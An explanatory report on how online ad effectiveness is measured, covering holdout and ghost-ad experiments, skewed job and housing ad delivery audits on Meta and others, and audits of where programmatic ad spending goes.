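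Websites on Google's display network can reject an ad after Google has selected it, and Google can't observe which ads they would have rejected in the control group. Johnson and colleagues therefore also developed predicted ghost ads. With this method, the platform simulates the auction for people in both groups before checking which group each person is in. Think with Google's *A Revolution in Measuring Ad Effectiveness* presents the technique to advertisers as a way to identify people in the control group who would have seen the ad.

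The replacement ad also makes the test more realistic. If the shoe company stopped advertising, a rival's ad might take its place and draw away some customers. A ghost-ad test measures that loss, which a test using charity ads misses.

### Facebook's experiments against statistical estimates

Most campaigns have no holdout group, so analysts compare people who saw the ads with people who didn't and adjust for differences between the two groups. Researchers could test this approach on Facebook's data by checking the adjusted estimates against an experiment on the same campaign.

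Facebook's free tool for such experiments, Conversion Lift, works much like ghost ads. When the advertiser's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, the runner-up appears instead. But the comparison covers everyone for whom the ad entered at least one auction. Analysts then divide the result by the share of people who saw the ad.

In one campaign from the 2018 study by Gordon and colleagues, a retailer ran ads for two weeks in an experiment with 25.5 million people. In the group eligible for the ads, 0.045% bought something online, against 0.033% in the control group. The researchers disguised the real rates but kept their proportions. Only 37% of the eligible group saw the ads, so the difference of 0.012 percentage points between the groups implies an increase of about 0.033 points among those who did. They bought at a rate of 0.079% and would have bought at 0.046% without the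 ads, a lift, or proportional increase, of about 73%.

Without the control group, an analyst would have seen that 0.079% of people who saw the ads bought, compared with 0.025% of eligible people who didn't see them, an apparent lift of 216%. (The draft prints 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) With the richest data on each person, several statistical methods came reasonably close to the true lift of 73%. But in the campaign where the true lift was 2.4%, the closest estimate was 1,306%, and in another campaign most methods underestimated the lift. Without an experiment, an analyst could not tell whether an estimate was close, too high or too low.

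Fifteen campaigns might have been unusual, so Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with 663 Facebook experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried two methods, the first of which, called matching, groups people by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compares viewers with non-viewers in each group. The second, a machine-learning method, also estimates each person's chance of buying and uses both estimates to correct the comparison.

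| Action measured | Median lift in experiments | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the experimental results than a simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers, but they were still far off. For final steps, the typical machine-learning estimate differed from the experimental result by 57 percentage points, while the typical lift was only 5%. The methods did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for ads that follow people who have visited the advertiser's site. This makes sense, since past visitors are the most likely to buy without an ad.

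Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to missing data. To correct for who sees an ad, an analyst would need the data the platform's software had in every auction, including the auctions the ad lost. Platforms generally don't keep such records, because there are billions of auctions a day. The researchers doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms could do better with their poorer data.

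### Evidence that ads do work

Online ads can still be effective. In the larger Facebook study, ads had a statistically significant effect on about 70% of the measured outcomes, and nearly all of those effects were positive. These were large campaigns by companies that chose to experiment, so the results may not hold for every advertiser. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions across 432 experiments on Google's display network. Although the two sets of experiments cover different companies and kinds of ads, both suggest that the typical campaign raises purchases by a few percent.

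Retargeting, the practice of showing ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's site, can cause sales, even though its audience has already shown interest and might buy without the ads. In the ghost-ads study, a retargeting campaign for an online sports retailer raised sales by 10.8% over a control group of similar visitors. Whether the campaign was profitable also depends on its cost and the retailer's margin.

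Ads on searches for a company's own name can be worth buying when rivals advertise on the same searches, though they looked wasteful in eBay's experiment. In *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (2018), Simonov, Nosko and Rao studied experiments covering thousands of brands on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When no rivals advertised, a brand's own ad raised visits to its site by only 1% to 4%. When rivals advertised, they took 18% to 42% of the brand's clicks if it bought no ad, and 1% to 5% if it bought the top position.

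A hotel that stops advertising on searches for its own name may therefore save money for a month, then lose guests once a booking site notices and advertises there instead. Much of the ad's value to the hotel comes from preventing a loss that other companies' ads would cause, and the search engine gets paid whichever company advertises.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence in favor of automated targeting. An experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers tested what would happen if Meta's software couldn't use the purchase reports from advertisers' own sites. The median cost of winning an additional customer would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19, and small advertisers would lose the most.

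These figures count customers who bought because of the ads, not customers credited to them. Software that learns from purchase reports may spend too much on people who would buy anyway, but it still finds persuadable customers more cheaply than software without the reports. The comparison doesn't show how much better the software would do if it could learn directly which purchases its ads caused.

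### A/B tests that show each ad to different people

Advertisers more often want to know which of two ads works better. Google and Meta both offer A/B tests that randomly assign people to one ad or the other, but the delivery software still chooses which people in each group see the ad. As a result, the two ads reach different kinds of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call "divergent delivery" in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*. The test therefore mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of its audience.

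Stone's *Market Researchers and Online Advertisers, Are A-B Tests Leading You Astray?*, a press release about the study, uses the example of a landscaping company that specializes in native plants and saving water. The company might test an ad about saving water against one about beautiful gardens, with its potential customers split evenly between outdoor enthusiasts and home decorators.

| | Water ad | Beauty ad |
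|---|---|---|
| Click rate among outdoor enthusiasts | 3% | 0.5% |
| Click rate among home decorators | 2% | 3.5% |
| Result if both ads reach an even mix | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Result if each ad goes 80% to its better audience | 2.8% | 2.9% |

In the platform's test, the beauty ad beats the water ad by 2.9% to 2.8%. If the company then prints the beauty ad on a leaflet for every house in town, it has chosen the wrong ad, because the water ad does better with a mixed audience. The company couldn't tell this from the test report, which doesn't list the traits the software used to choose each audience.

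The result is still useful if the company only wants to know which ad to keep running on the same platform. The software will probably keep sending each ad to the audience that responds better to it, so the company can expect click rates close to the 2.9% and 2.8% it measured. However, click rates do not show how many sales each ad caused, and neither ad has a holdout group to measure that. Adding one for each ad would show the sales caused by each combination of ad and audience, but would still not separate the effect of the ad from that of the audience.

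According to the abstract of *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz demonstrated the pattern with a test on a major ad platform. Marketing researchers have often used such tests to study how people respond to a message. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) object to how their peers describe these studies. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) objects more narrowly to presenting the tests as balanced experiments. It says that the tests have uses, but that academic researchers should also disclose the limitation.

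### Software that bids for caused conversions

The obvious remedy is to reward software for the conversions its ads cause. In 2025, Meta introduced a version of this called incremental attribution, which "optimizes for incremental conversions in real-time rather than total conversions" (PPC Land, 2026). In the earlier example, it should bid more for the person who has never heard of the shop and less for the one with shoes in the basket.

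Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) reports that the latest model produced 24% more incremental conversions than the company's standard attribution model. Meta also says that the feature reached an annual run rate of several billion dollars within seven months of its launch. That is small compared with the company's nearly $200 billion in ad revenue for 2025.

A 24% gain would matter to most advertisers, but it may not make their ads profitable. For the shop that spent $100,000, it would raise the sales caused by its ads from $100,000 to $124,000 if spending and order sizes stayed the same. The profit on those sales, before the cost of the ads, would be $49,600, so the shop would lose $50,400 instead of $60,000. To break even, it would need those sales to rise by 150%.

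Meta's announcement does not explain how the company measured the 24%. Meta also does not report how many advertisers took part, how long the test ran, how precise the estimate is, or whether a few large campaigns dominate the average. If the figure is accurate, Meta's standard model had been missing many customers its ads could have persuaded.

Software cannot easily predict which conversions an ad will cause, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the ad. The Facebook studies showed that such predictions can be badly wrong when they rely on ordinary campaign data. Results from past experiments are a better source, and Meta has many of them. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer have since proposed using these results to predict the effects of campaigns that had no holdout group. This could work well for campaigns that resemble the tested ones, but a new product or kind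 of ad would still need its own test.

In 2025 Google lowered the minimum budget for its incrementality tests to about $5,000, which opened them to many companies that couldn't afford one before. But tests this small are still imprecise, because sales are noisy. At the shop's cost of 10 cents a person, $5,000 pays for ads to 50,000 people. If another 50,000 are not shown the ads, the margin of error is about 25 cents a person, while the true effect is 10 cents. Roughly one such test in eight would show the shop making a profit on ads that actually lose money.

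Google partly gets around this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the new data with an expectation based on earlier evidence. When the new data are weak, the result depends mostly on that expectation. This is a reasonable way to estimate a small campaign's effect if the expectation is sound, but a small advertiser cannot judge whether it is. Tests of more frequent and less variable actions, such as sign-ups, also need fewer people than tests of sales.

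### Who runs the tests and who can check them

The company that sells the ads runs most of these experiments. When a platform runs a lift test, it assigns people to groups, decides which ads they see, matches purchases to people and calculates the result. The advertiser supplies the purchase reports and receives the result.

This arrangement makes sense because only the platform knows which ads would have won in the control group, and logged-in accounts let it keep a person in the same group across a phone and a computer. But the platform also has an interest in the answer, and even an honest platform can make mistakes. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed a bug in its testing system that had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures for about a year. Gordon and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that the bug didn't affect their results because they had taken their data from an earlier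 stage of Facebook's records, which advertisers couldn't do.

The published research depends on the platforms too. Moakler worked at Meta, and two authors of the 2018 study worked at Facebook. To get the data for an earlier version of the 2022 paper, Gordon and Zettelmeyer had to become part-time Facebook employees, working three hours a week. Lewis and Rao ran much of their research at Yahoo and had moved to Google and Microsoft by the time of their 2013 draft. Researchers with this kind of access have still published findings unwelcome to ad sellers, including those in Lewis and Rao's draft. But outsiders can't repeat the analyses, and platforms can decide which questions researchers get to study.

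An advertiser can avoid most of this dependence with a geographic test like eBay's. It stops its ads in some regions, chosen at random, keeps them running in others, and compares sales using its own records. The platform only has to apply the regional settings, and because the advertiser counts every sale, the result includes purchases in stores and by people who never clicked. The estimate can be imprecise, because a country may have only a couple of hundred suitable regions, and their sales also vary with weather, local events and competitors' promotions.

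Geographic tests are especially useful for end-to-end campaigns, because the platform that runs these campaigns also reports their results. An advertiser could run an end-to-end campaign in a third of its regions, a manual campaign with the same budget in another third, and no ads on the platform in the rest. The regions without ads are needed to estimate how many sales each campaign causes. If the end-to-end campaign got credit for $400,000 of sales but caused $100,000, while the manual one got credit for $350,000 and caused $150,000, comparing the platform's reports would favor the wrong campaign. The same doubt applies to Meta's average 22% improvement in return on ad spend from Advantage+ sales campaigns, which PPC Land also reported, because return on ad spend normally counts credited sales.

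Independent evidence on end-to-end campaigns from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from commercial testing firms such as Haus, which run geographic experiments for advertisers. These firms don't sell ad space, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they do profit when advertisers distrust platform reports. Their clients are also unusual in paying to measure how many extra sales their ads cause, so averages across them may not apply to a company that has never run a test.

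None of these methods works well for the smallest advertisers. A pizzeria that spends $3,000 a month falls below Google's minimum unless it saves up for two months, and it serves only one region. The owner could turn the ads off in randomly chosen weeks and compare total orders, including those made by phone and at the counter. That would cost nothing to set up, but it might take most of a year to separate the effect of the ads from the effects of rain, school holidays and televised football.

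## Audits of who sees an ad when the algorithm chooses

Delivery software can distort an A/B test by showing each ad to a different group of people, and it also shows job and apartment ads to different groups. An employer may ask for as many applicants as possible, set no limit on sex or race, and still reach an audience that is nearly all men. Researchers call this skewed delivery. In the United States it may be illegal, because federal law prohibits discrimination in advertising housing, jobs and credit. Outsiders can't inspect the software, so auditors buy ads and compare who receives them.

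### Three explanations for a lopsided audience

Suppose an employer bids $10 per application, and the platform's software predicts that 0.12% of men and 0.10% of women who see the ad will apply. Showing the ad is then worth 1.2 cents for a man and 1.0 cent for a woman. If rivals bid 1.1 cents for everyone, the ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. Real bids vary, so the result is rarely this extreme, but an auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad.

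Prices could produce the same audience. If the software predicts 0.12% for both sexes but rivals bid 1.1 cents for men and 1.3 cents for women, the employer again reaches only men. It may also be that more men than women were online while the ad ran. The employer's report would look much the same in all three cases.

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and math, and aimed it at all adults. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2.0 million. Among people aged 35 to 44, men received 45% more impressions than women. Ad prices seem to explain the difference.

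Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men (0.167% against 0.131%), so click rates don't seem to explain why the software showed it to fewer women. Women were also more active on Facebook, and the gap between men's and women's exposure was no larger in countries where women had less education or took less part in the labor market. But Facebook suggested higher bids for reaching women, especially at the ages where women saw the fewest ads. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that retailers pay more to reach women because women control much of household shopping. A shampoo brand could therefore outbid a careers ad for space on women's screens, and fewer women would see the careers ad.

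The advertiser couldn't have noticed this from its costs, because it paid about 12 cents a click for both sexes. It had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it probably lost the expensive auctions to show women the ad.

This evidence is indirect, since suggested bids are only a rough guide to real prices. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of budget directly by running the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high budgets.

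### Running two ads at once

To separate the effect of the platform's predictions from the effect of prices, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget, goal and target audience. Rivals' bids and the mix of people online affect all the ads equally, so if the ads still reach different people, the difference must come from how the platform treats their content. Auditors therefore compare the ads with each other rather than with an even split, since two ads might both reach 60% women just because more women were online.

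Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers used location as a stand-in for race. They took names from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, and uploaded lists of, for example, white voters from around Raleigh and Black voters from around Charlotte. They could then count an impression in Raleigh as one shown to a white person. For housing ads, they repeated the test with the places reversed, in case people in the two areas wanted different homes.

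"Discrimination through Optimization", a 2019 study of Facebook's ad delivery, reports on ads for 11 kinds of job, each advertised with five different pictures. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white. Ads for janitors reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% Black for one ad to more than 72% Black for another.

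The software might have learned these patterns from the first people to click. To check, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. They aimed these ads at all American adults. The audience was about 60% men when the hidden images were of stereotypically male interest, and about 45% men when they were of stereotypically female interest. Viewers couldn't tell the ads apart, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images and predicted who would respond.

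| Test | What the auditor changes | What a difference in audience points to |
|---|---|---|
| Same ad, several budgets | Budget | The price of reaching some groups |
| Different ads, same time and budget | The ad | The platform's predictions about the ad |
| Nearly invisible images | Image data that only software can read | Predictions made before anyone reacts |
| Similar jobs at different employers | The employer | Predictions unrelated to qualifications |

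### Jobs that need the same qualifications

US law lets employers prefer people with genuine qualifications for a job, so a platform could defend showing lumber ads to men on the grounds that more men have done the work. To address this defense, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired jobs with similar requirements at companies or in industries with very different shares of women.

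| Job | Mostly men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (more than 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewelry stores) |

The researchers used neutral pictures and wording, spent up to $50 on each ad, and tested every pair on three audiences. On Facebook, the ad for the employer in the right-hand column reached a larger share of women in all nine comparisons. Delivering pizza takes much the same skills as delivering groceries, so qualifications can't easily explain the result. The software seems to have reproduced the gender makeup of each workforce.

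On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. This suggests that skewed delivery isn't inevitable, but the samples were small. In one LinkedIn test, women received 49% of the Domino's impressions and 54% of the Instacart impressions for which the researchers could infer the viewer's sex. With fewer than 500 such impressions per ad, the test was too small to show whether the gap was a real effect or due to chance.

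The advertiser's goal also affected the skew. The Facebook ads in these nine comparisons used conversions as their goal. When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three tests for each job. An employer can therefore reduce the skew, but not remove it, by choosing the more neutral goal.

### Ads for colleges

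Later audits found similar patterns in other kinds of advertising. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the researchers showed ads for both kinds of college to audiences with equal numbers of Black and white people.

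In all six tests with neutral pictures, Meta delivered the for-profit college's ad to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. The gap widened with pictures like those the colleges use, growing from 7 to 11 percentage points for Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example. Seeing more for-profit college ads isn't clearly an advantage, because students at these colleges tend to earn less and default on their loans more often than comparable students elsewhere.

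The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows job ads, a lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). The campaign group Global Witness had earlier tested Facebook with real vacancies and gender-neutral pictures.

These audits cannot show intent, because software that learns from past clicks could produce every one of these results without anyone at Meta wanting them. They also cannot show how typical the results are. The researchers chose jobs and colleges where they expected a skew, ran most ads for a day or less on budgets of $20 to $50, and often relied on voters in a single state. Ali and colleagues warn that other companies' lumber ads may reach different audiences from theirs. The audits measure only who sees an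 ad, so they cannot show who gets the job.

### The 2022 settlement and Meta's variance reduction system

In June 2022 Meta settled the Justice Department's first lawsuit over algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The settlement put Meta's housing ads under court oversight, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022). Meta agreed to build a new delivery system for these ads and to drop a tool called Special Ad Audience, according to NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). Meta introduced this system, called the variance reduction system, in January 2023 and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

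*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta calculates the variance. Meta first measures how all ad impressions from the past 30 days were divided between groups among people who fit the advertiser's settings. Once the housing ad is running, it measures the same shares for that ad alone. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares. Suppose women received 50% of all impressions but 60% of the housing ad's. Women are 10 points over and men 10 points under, so the variance is 10%, which is also the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from women to men to make the shares match.

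The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids for different people to close the gap. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which change would help, without receiving the person's sex or race. To measure the gap by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes. The comparison with all recent ads already accounts for who is online, so the system corrects for predictions and prices together, without separating their effects.

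The settlement requires that, among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% have a variance of no more than 10% by sex and 81% have a variance of no more than 10% by estimated race.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks whether Meta meets these targets. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports from June 2023 to October 2024. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies, but it runs no test ads and can't look at Meta's internal data. It can therefore catch an error in the calculation more easily than one in the data.

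Imana and colleagues independently tested the system by placing the same ad twice and labeling only one copy as housing, which turns the system on. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they advertised things like hair products and golf instead. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. However, the researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average audience of the labeled ads. The test therefore shows that the system moves very different ads toward the same racial mix, but not that this is the mix the settlement requires.

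The correction also reduced the ads' reach by an average of 9.8% across 36 comparisons by race or sex, and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. The voluntary version for job and credit ads seems much weaker. The hair ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 55% to 60% when the researchers labeled it as a job or credit ad, and about 44% when they labeled it as housing. That comparison covers only one ad and three audiences, so it is suggestive at most.

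The settlement's targets are based on impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, regardless of its size. Using data on political ads as a guide, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could leave the largest 19% of ads uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race, even though those ads made up about 79% of impressions. They found no evidence that Meta does this.

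A simpler method divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most test comparisons, it reached more people in every group than Meta's variance reduction system did for the same money. The extra cost therefore comes from Meta's design, and fairer delivery doesn't have to be so expensive.

### Adding the missing constraint

The employer in the first example asked for as many applications as its money would buy, not for an audience of men, but men's applications were the cheapest to get. Software is free to break any constraint that its goal omits. It is easy to forget to specify that women should see a job ad too, because an employer advertising in a newspaper doesn't have to.

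Advertisers have a harder time noticing the problem. An employer on Facebook can check how many women saw its ad, but it can't check race without an elaborate workaround like the auditors'. Meta also doesn't tell advertisers how the variance reduction system has changed their bids or costs.

An advertiser that notices the skew may still be unable to correct it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that both would see the careers ad equally often. The platform rejected the campaigns because federal law prohibits aiming a job ad at only one sex.

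Advertisers have more freedom outside these protected categories. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted the audience to be half men and half women, partly because women owned fewer of the state's businesses. From April to November 2024, the ads went disproportionately to people Google had labeled as male.

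Separate campaigns for men and women would have corrected the skew, but they would have excluded everyone whose sex Google couldn't infer. Those people are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to reach them. In early 2025 the researchers divided the budget in a way that included them. This reduced the skew and cost less than targeting by sex alone, though more than leaving the choice to Google. The agency got closer to the audience it wanted only because it had compared its reports with the state's population, and it still had to rely on Google's guesses about who was a man or a woman.

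## Audits of where the money goes on the open web

A company that buys ads from Google or Meta depends largely on the seller's records. On the open web, the buying platform, the exchange and the publisher each record the same impression, so an auditor can in principle compare their records and trace the money. Advertisers' trade bodies in Britain and the United States have organized several such audits. The early audits could trace only part of the money, and the American one found that bidding software had spent heavily on sites built to attract ad spending.

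### Matching one impression across several companies

Suppose a shoe shop's ad appears once beside a newspaper article. The shop's buying platform records a payment of 1.00 cent for it. The exchange records that it received 0.85 cents and passed 0.73 cents to the newspaper. An auditor who can match both records to the same impression knows that the exchange kept 0.12 cents and that 0.15 cents went missing between the platform and the exchange. Without that match, the auditor has only each company's totals, which cover different campaigns and dates.

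Matching the records took 15 months in the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), which the accounting firm PwC carried out for the Incorporated Society of British Advertisers (ISBA). The study covered 15 advertisers and 12 publishers, connected by nearly 300 chains of intermediaries. PwC sometimes needed approval from four companies to see one set of records. Some companies kept a line for each impression, while others kept only totals. One wrote a date as 11.01.20 and another as 1581900137000, and some rounded payments to the penny while others recorded tiny fractions of a penny.

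The advertisers bought 267 million impressions on these publishers' sites between January and March 2020. PwC could match 31 million of them, or 12%. Publishers received an average of 51% of what the advertisers spent on the matched impressions. Agencies took 7%, buying platforms 8%, exchanges 8%, and other technology such as ad serving and data 11%. PwC could not attribute the remaining 15% to anyone.

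This "unknown delta" is the gap between the winning bid the buying platform recorded and the revenue the exchange recorded. It ranged from 0% to 86% of spending, depending on the chain. Hidden fees could explain it, but so could currency conversion, resale between exchanges, bid shading after the auction or missing data. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone stole the money.

The 15% also understates how much PwC could not see, because it applies only to the matched impressions. The 12 publishers accounted for 19% of the advertisers' impressions, and the matched ones made up about 2% of all the impressions the advertisers had bought. The 12 were also well-known publishers, where an audit is most likely to go well.

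PwC repeated the study, and ISBA published the results in January 2023. Mi3's *ISBA study finds greater transparency* reported that the untraceable share fell from 15% to 3%, helped by better access to records and more standard formats. *Publishers praise programmatic progress, but now urge scrutiny of the long tail* (McCarthy, 2023) reported that the share reaching publishers rose by 8%, presumably percentage points. But critics told Mi3 that the industry still couldn't match 96% of impressions from end to end. If that figure covers everything the advertisers bought, the matched share roughly doubled from 2% in 2020 to 4%.

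### How much of a dollar buys a usable impression

An ad can reach a publisher's page and still be worthless, for example if it loads at the bottom and the reader never scrolls down. The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), by the US Association of National Advertisers (ANA), therefore added records from verification firms, which run code alongside an ad to check whether it was visible and whether the visitor was a person.

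The study covered 21 advertisers, $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. Another 46 companies wanted to take part, but legal and other obstacles kept them from obtaining their own records. Among the companies that did supply records, more than 99% of impressions matched, so by then permission was a bigger obstacle than incompatible formats.

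The ANA found that 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform paid for a usable impression, meaning one that was measurable, viewable, free of detected fraud and not on a made-for-advertising site. Intermediaries took 29 cents, and the other 35 cents went to publishers for impressions that failed at least one of these tests. ISBA's 51% measured what publishers received, so it is not comparable to the 36 cents. The closest American figure is the 71 cents that went to publishers, though it leaves out agency fees.

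The association now publishes a benchmark every quarter. The newest, from the ANA (2026), covers the second quarter of 2026.

| Where a dollar goes after it enters the buying platform | Cents |
|---|---|
| Buying platform, data and exchange | 27.2 |
| Ads that were measured but not viewable | 10.1 |
| Ads that couldn't be measured, or ran on made-for-advertising sites | 17.5 |
| Detected invalid traffic, such as bots | 0.1 |
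| Usable impressions | 45.1 |

If the shoe shop puts $1,000 into its buying platform, about $272 pays for software, data and the exchange, and $728 reaches publishers. Of that $728, $451 buys usable impressions. In the previous quarter's breakdown, exchanges took a little under half of the intermediaries' share. These figures exclude agency fees. If the shop first paid an agency the 7% that ISBA found, about $419 of its $1,000 would go to usable impressions.

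The other $549 isn't all waste. The shop needs the work that the buying platform and the exchange do, and people may well have seen the ads that the verification firm couldn't measure. But "usable" is a low standard. The industry counts a display ad as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second, or two seconds for a video. An ad can meet that standard without anyone looking at it or buying shoes.

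| Period | Share of spending that bought usable impressions |
|---|---|
| 2023 study | 36% |
| 2024 | 43.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 39% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.1% |

The latest figure is a quarter higher than the 2023 one, but the rise was uneven, and the group of advertisers keeps changing. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) drew on 21 active advertisers in the third quarter of 2025, 35 in the fourth and 66 in the first quarter of 2026. The seven-point recovery that winter could therefore reflect better buying or a change in the group of advertisers.

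The association's announcements can also be confusing. The ANA (2025) announced in November that the share of spending "reaching publishers" had risen 11 points since 2023, to 47.1%. That can't be the share publishers received as revenue, which was already 71% in 2023. It fits the share spent on usable impressions, which was 36% that year. But the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) put the usable share for the same quarter at 39%. The benchmark reports results with and without connected television (streaming on a TV set), which probably explains the difference.

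### Made-for-advertising sites

Software can buy space on far more websites than any person could visit. Advertisers in the 2023 study used an average of 44,000 sites each, ranging from 3,627 to 222,534, although 3,000 sites supplied 86% of the impressions. Many of the sites, including some of the busy ones, existed mainly to collect ad money.

A made-for-advertising site pays less for its visitors than it earns from showing them ads. For example, it might pay 5 cents for each person who clicks on a sensational headline under a newspaper article. The headline leads to a slide show of ten pages with five ads on each, so one visitor produces 50 impressions. At $2 per thousand impressions, the site collects 10 cents, for a profit of 5 cents. It needs no reporters or regular readers, and it earns more by adding ads or refreshing them faster.

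These sites made up 21% of impressions and 15% of spending in the ANA's study. Their ads were measurable, usually viewable, and 25% cheaper than ads on other sites, and their visitors were mostly real people. Jounce Media, a research firm cited in the study, found that ads on them were at least 50% less likely to get credit for a sale. The table below uses the 25% and 50% figures, but its other numbers are invented.

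| | Ordinary site | Made-for-advertising site |
|---|---|---|
| Price per thousand impressions | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Share viewable | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per thousand viewable impressions | $5.00 | $3.75 |
| Sales per million viewable impressions | 100 | 50 |
| Cost per sale | $50 | $75 |

Software set to buy viewable impressions as cheaply as possible would move the whole budget to the made-for-advertising site. Its report would show a 25% saving, even though the cost of each sale would rise by half. The software would be following its instructions correctly. The advertiser asked for viewable impressions because they usually come with attentive readers, but the site's owner found a way to supply the impressions without the attention.

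In a survey by the Association of National Advertisers, advertisers rated brand safety, viewability and invalid traffic as the most important measures for programmatic campaigns, followed by reach and price. Sales, awareness and return on ad spend ranked lower. People interviewed for the study said that agencies' bonuses often depend on how much money they save the client, which gives agencies a reason to favor cheap impressions.

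A goal based on sales would steer the software away from many of these sites, but perhaps not all. If the attribution rule credits any ad the buyer was shown, a site that shows each visitor 50 ads has 50 chances to be credited for a purchase that would have happened anyway.

Checking the sites by hand doesn't reliably expose them either. Jounce found that many remove their ads when a visitor types in the address directly and fill the page with ads when the visitor arrives through a link. A marketing manager who looked up a suspicious site from a report could therefore see a respectable page.

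When the ANA released its first results in June 2023, it wrote that the 21% share showed "Advertisers are Not in Control of Media Placement Decisions". That goes a little too far. Individual advertisers' shares ranged from 0.13% to 42% of spending, so at least one company had largely avoided made-for-advertising sites while buying in the same market. It is more accurate to say that most advertisers weren't exercising control. Fewer than half of the media professionals surveyed had heard of these sites before the June report, and only 8% of companies tracked their spending on them.

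### Bots and invalid traffic

Invalid traffic is the industry's term for visits that shouldn't count toward an ad's audience. It includes visits from harmless programs that index the web and from bots that criminals run to earn ad money. Among the advertisers in the 2023 study, it made up 0.78% of impressions and 0.69% of spending, or less than $1 million of the $123 million.

Verification firms measure the rate of bot traffic after several rounds of filtering. The publisher, the exchange and the buying platform may each remove suspicious traffic before the ad runs, and the advertiser can pay for another filter. A verification firm then checks the impressions that got through, and it is more likely to miss bots that imitate people well. Suppose 900 people and 100 bots visit a page, and the filters stop 80 of the bots. The ad loads for 900 people and 20 bots. If the firm recognizes 8 of those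 bots, it reports a bot rate of 0.9%, although the true rate is 2.2%.

The advertisers in the study were also more careful than most. The Media Rating Council, which accredits verification firms, told the ANA that large firms usually find rates of 1% to 3% for large clients. In the study, the rate was twice as high on sites outside the 3,000 busiest as on the 500 busiest.

Estimates of all ad fraud are far larger. Juniper Research, a forecasting firm whose numbers sellers of anti-fraud software often quote, put the worldwide loss at $84 billion for 2023, or 22% of online ad spending. This figure comes from a model that depends on assumptions about undetected fraud, not from matched records, and it covers more than the open web, including fraud in mobile apps. It can't be checked against the measured 0.78%, and neither number should be used in place of the other. The 0.78% is best read as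 a minimum for careful advertisers.

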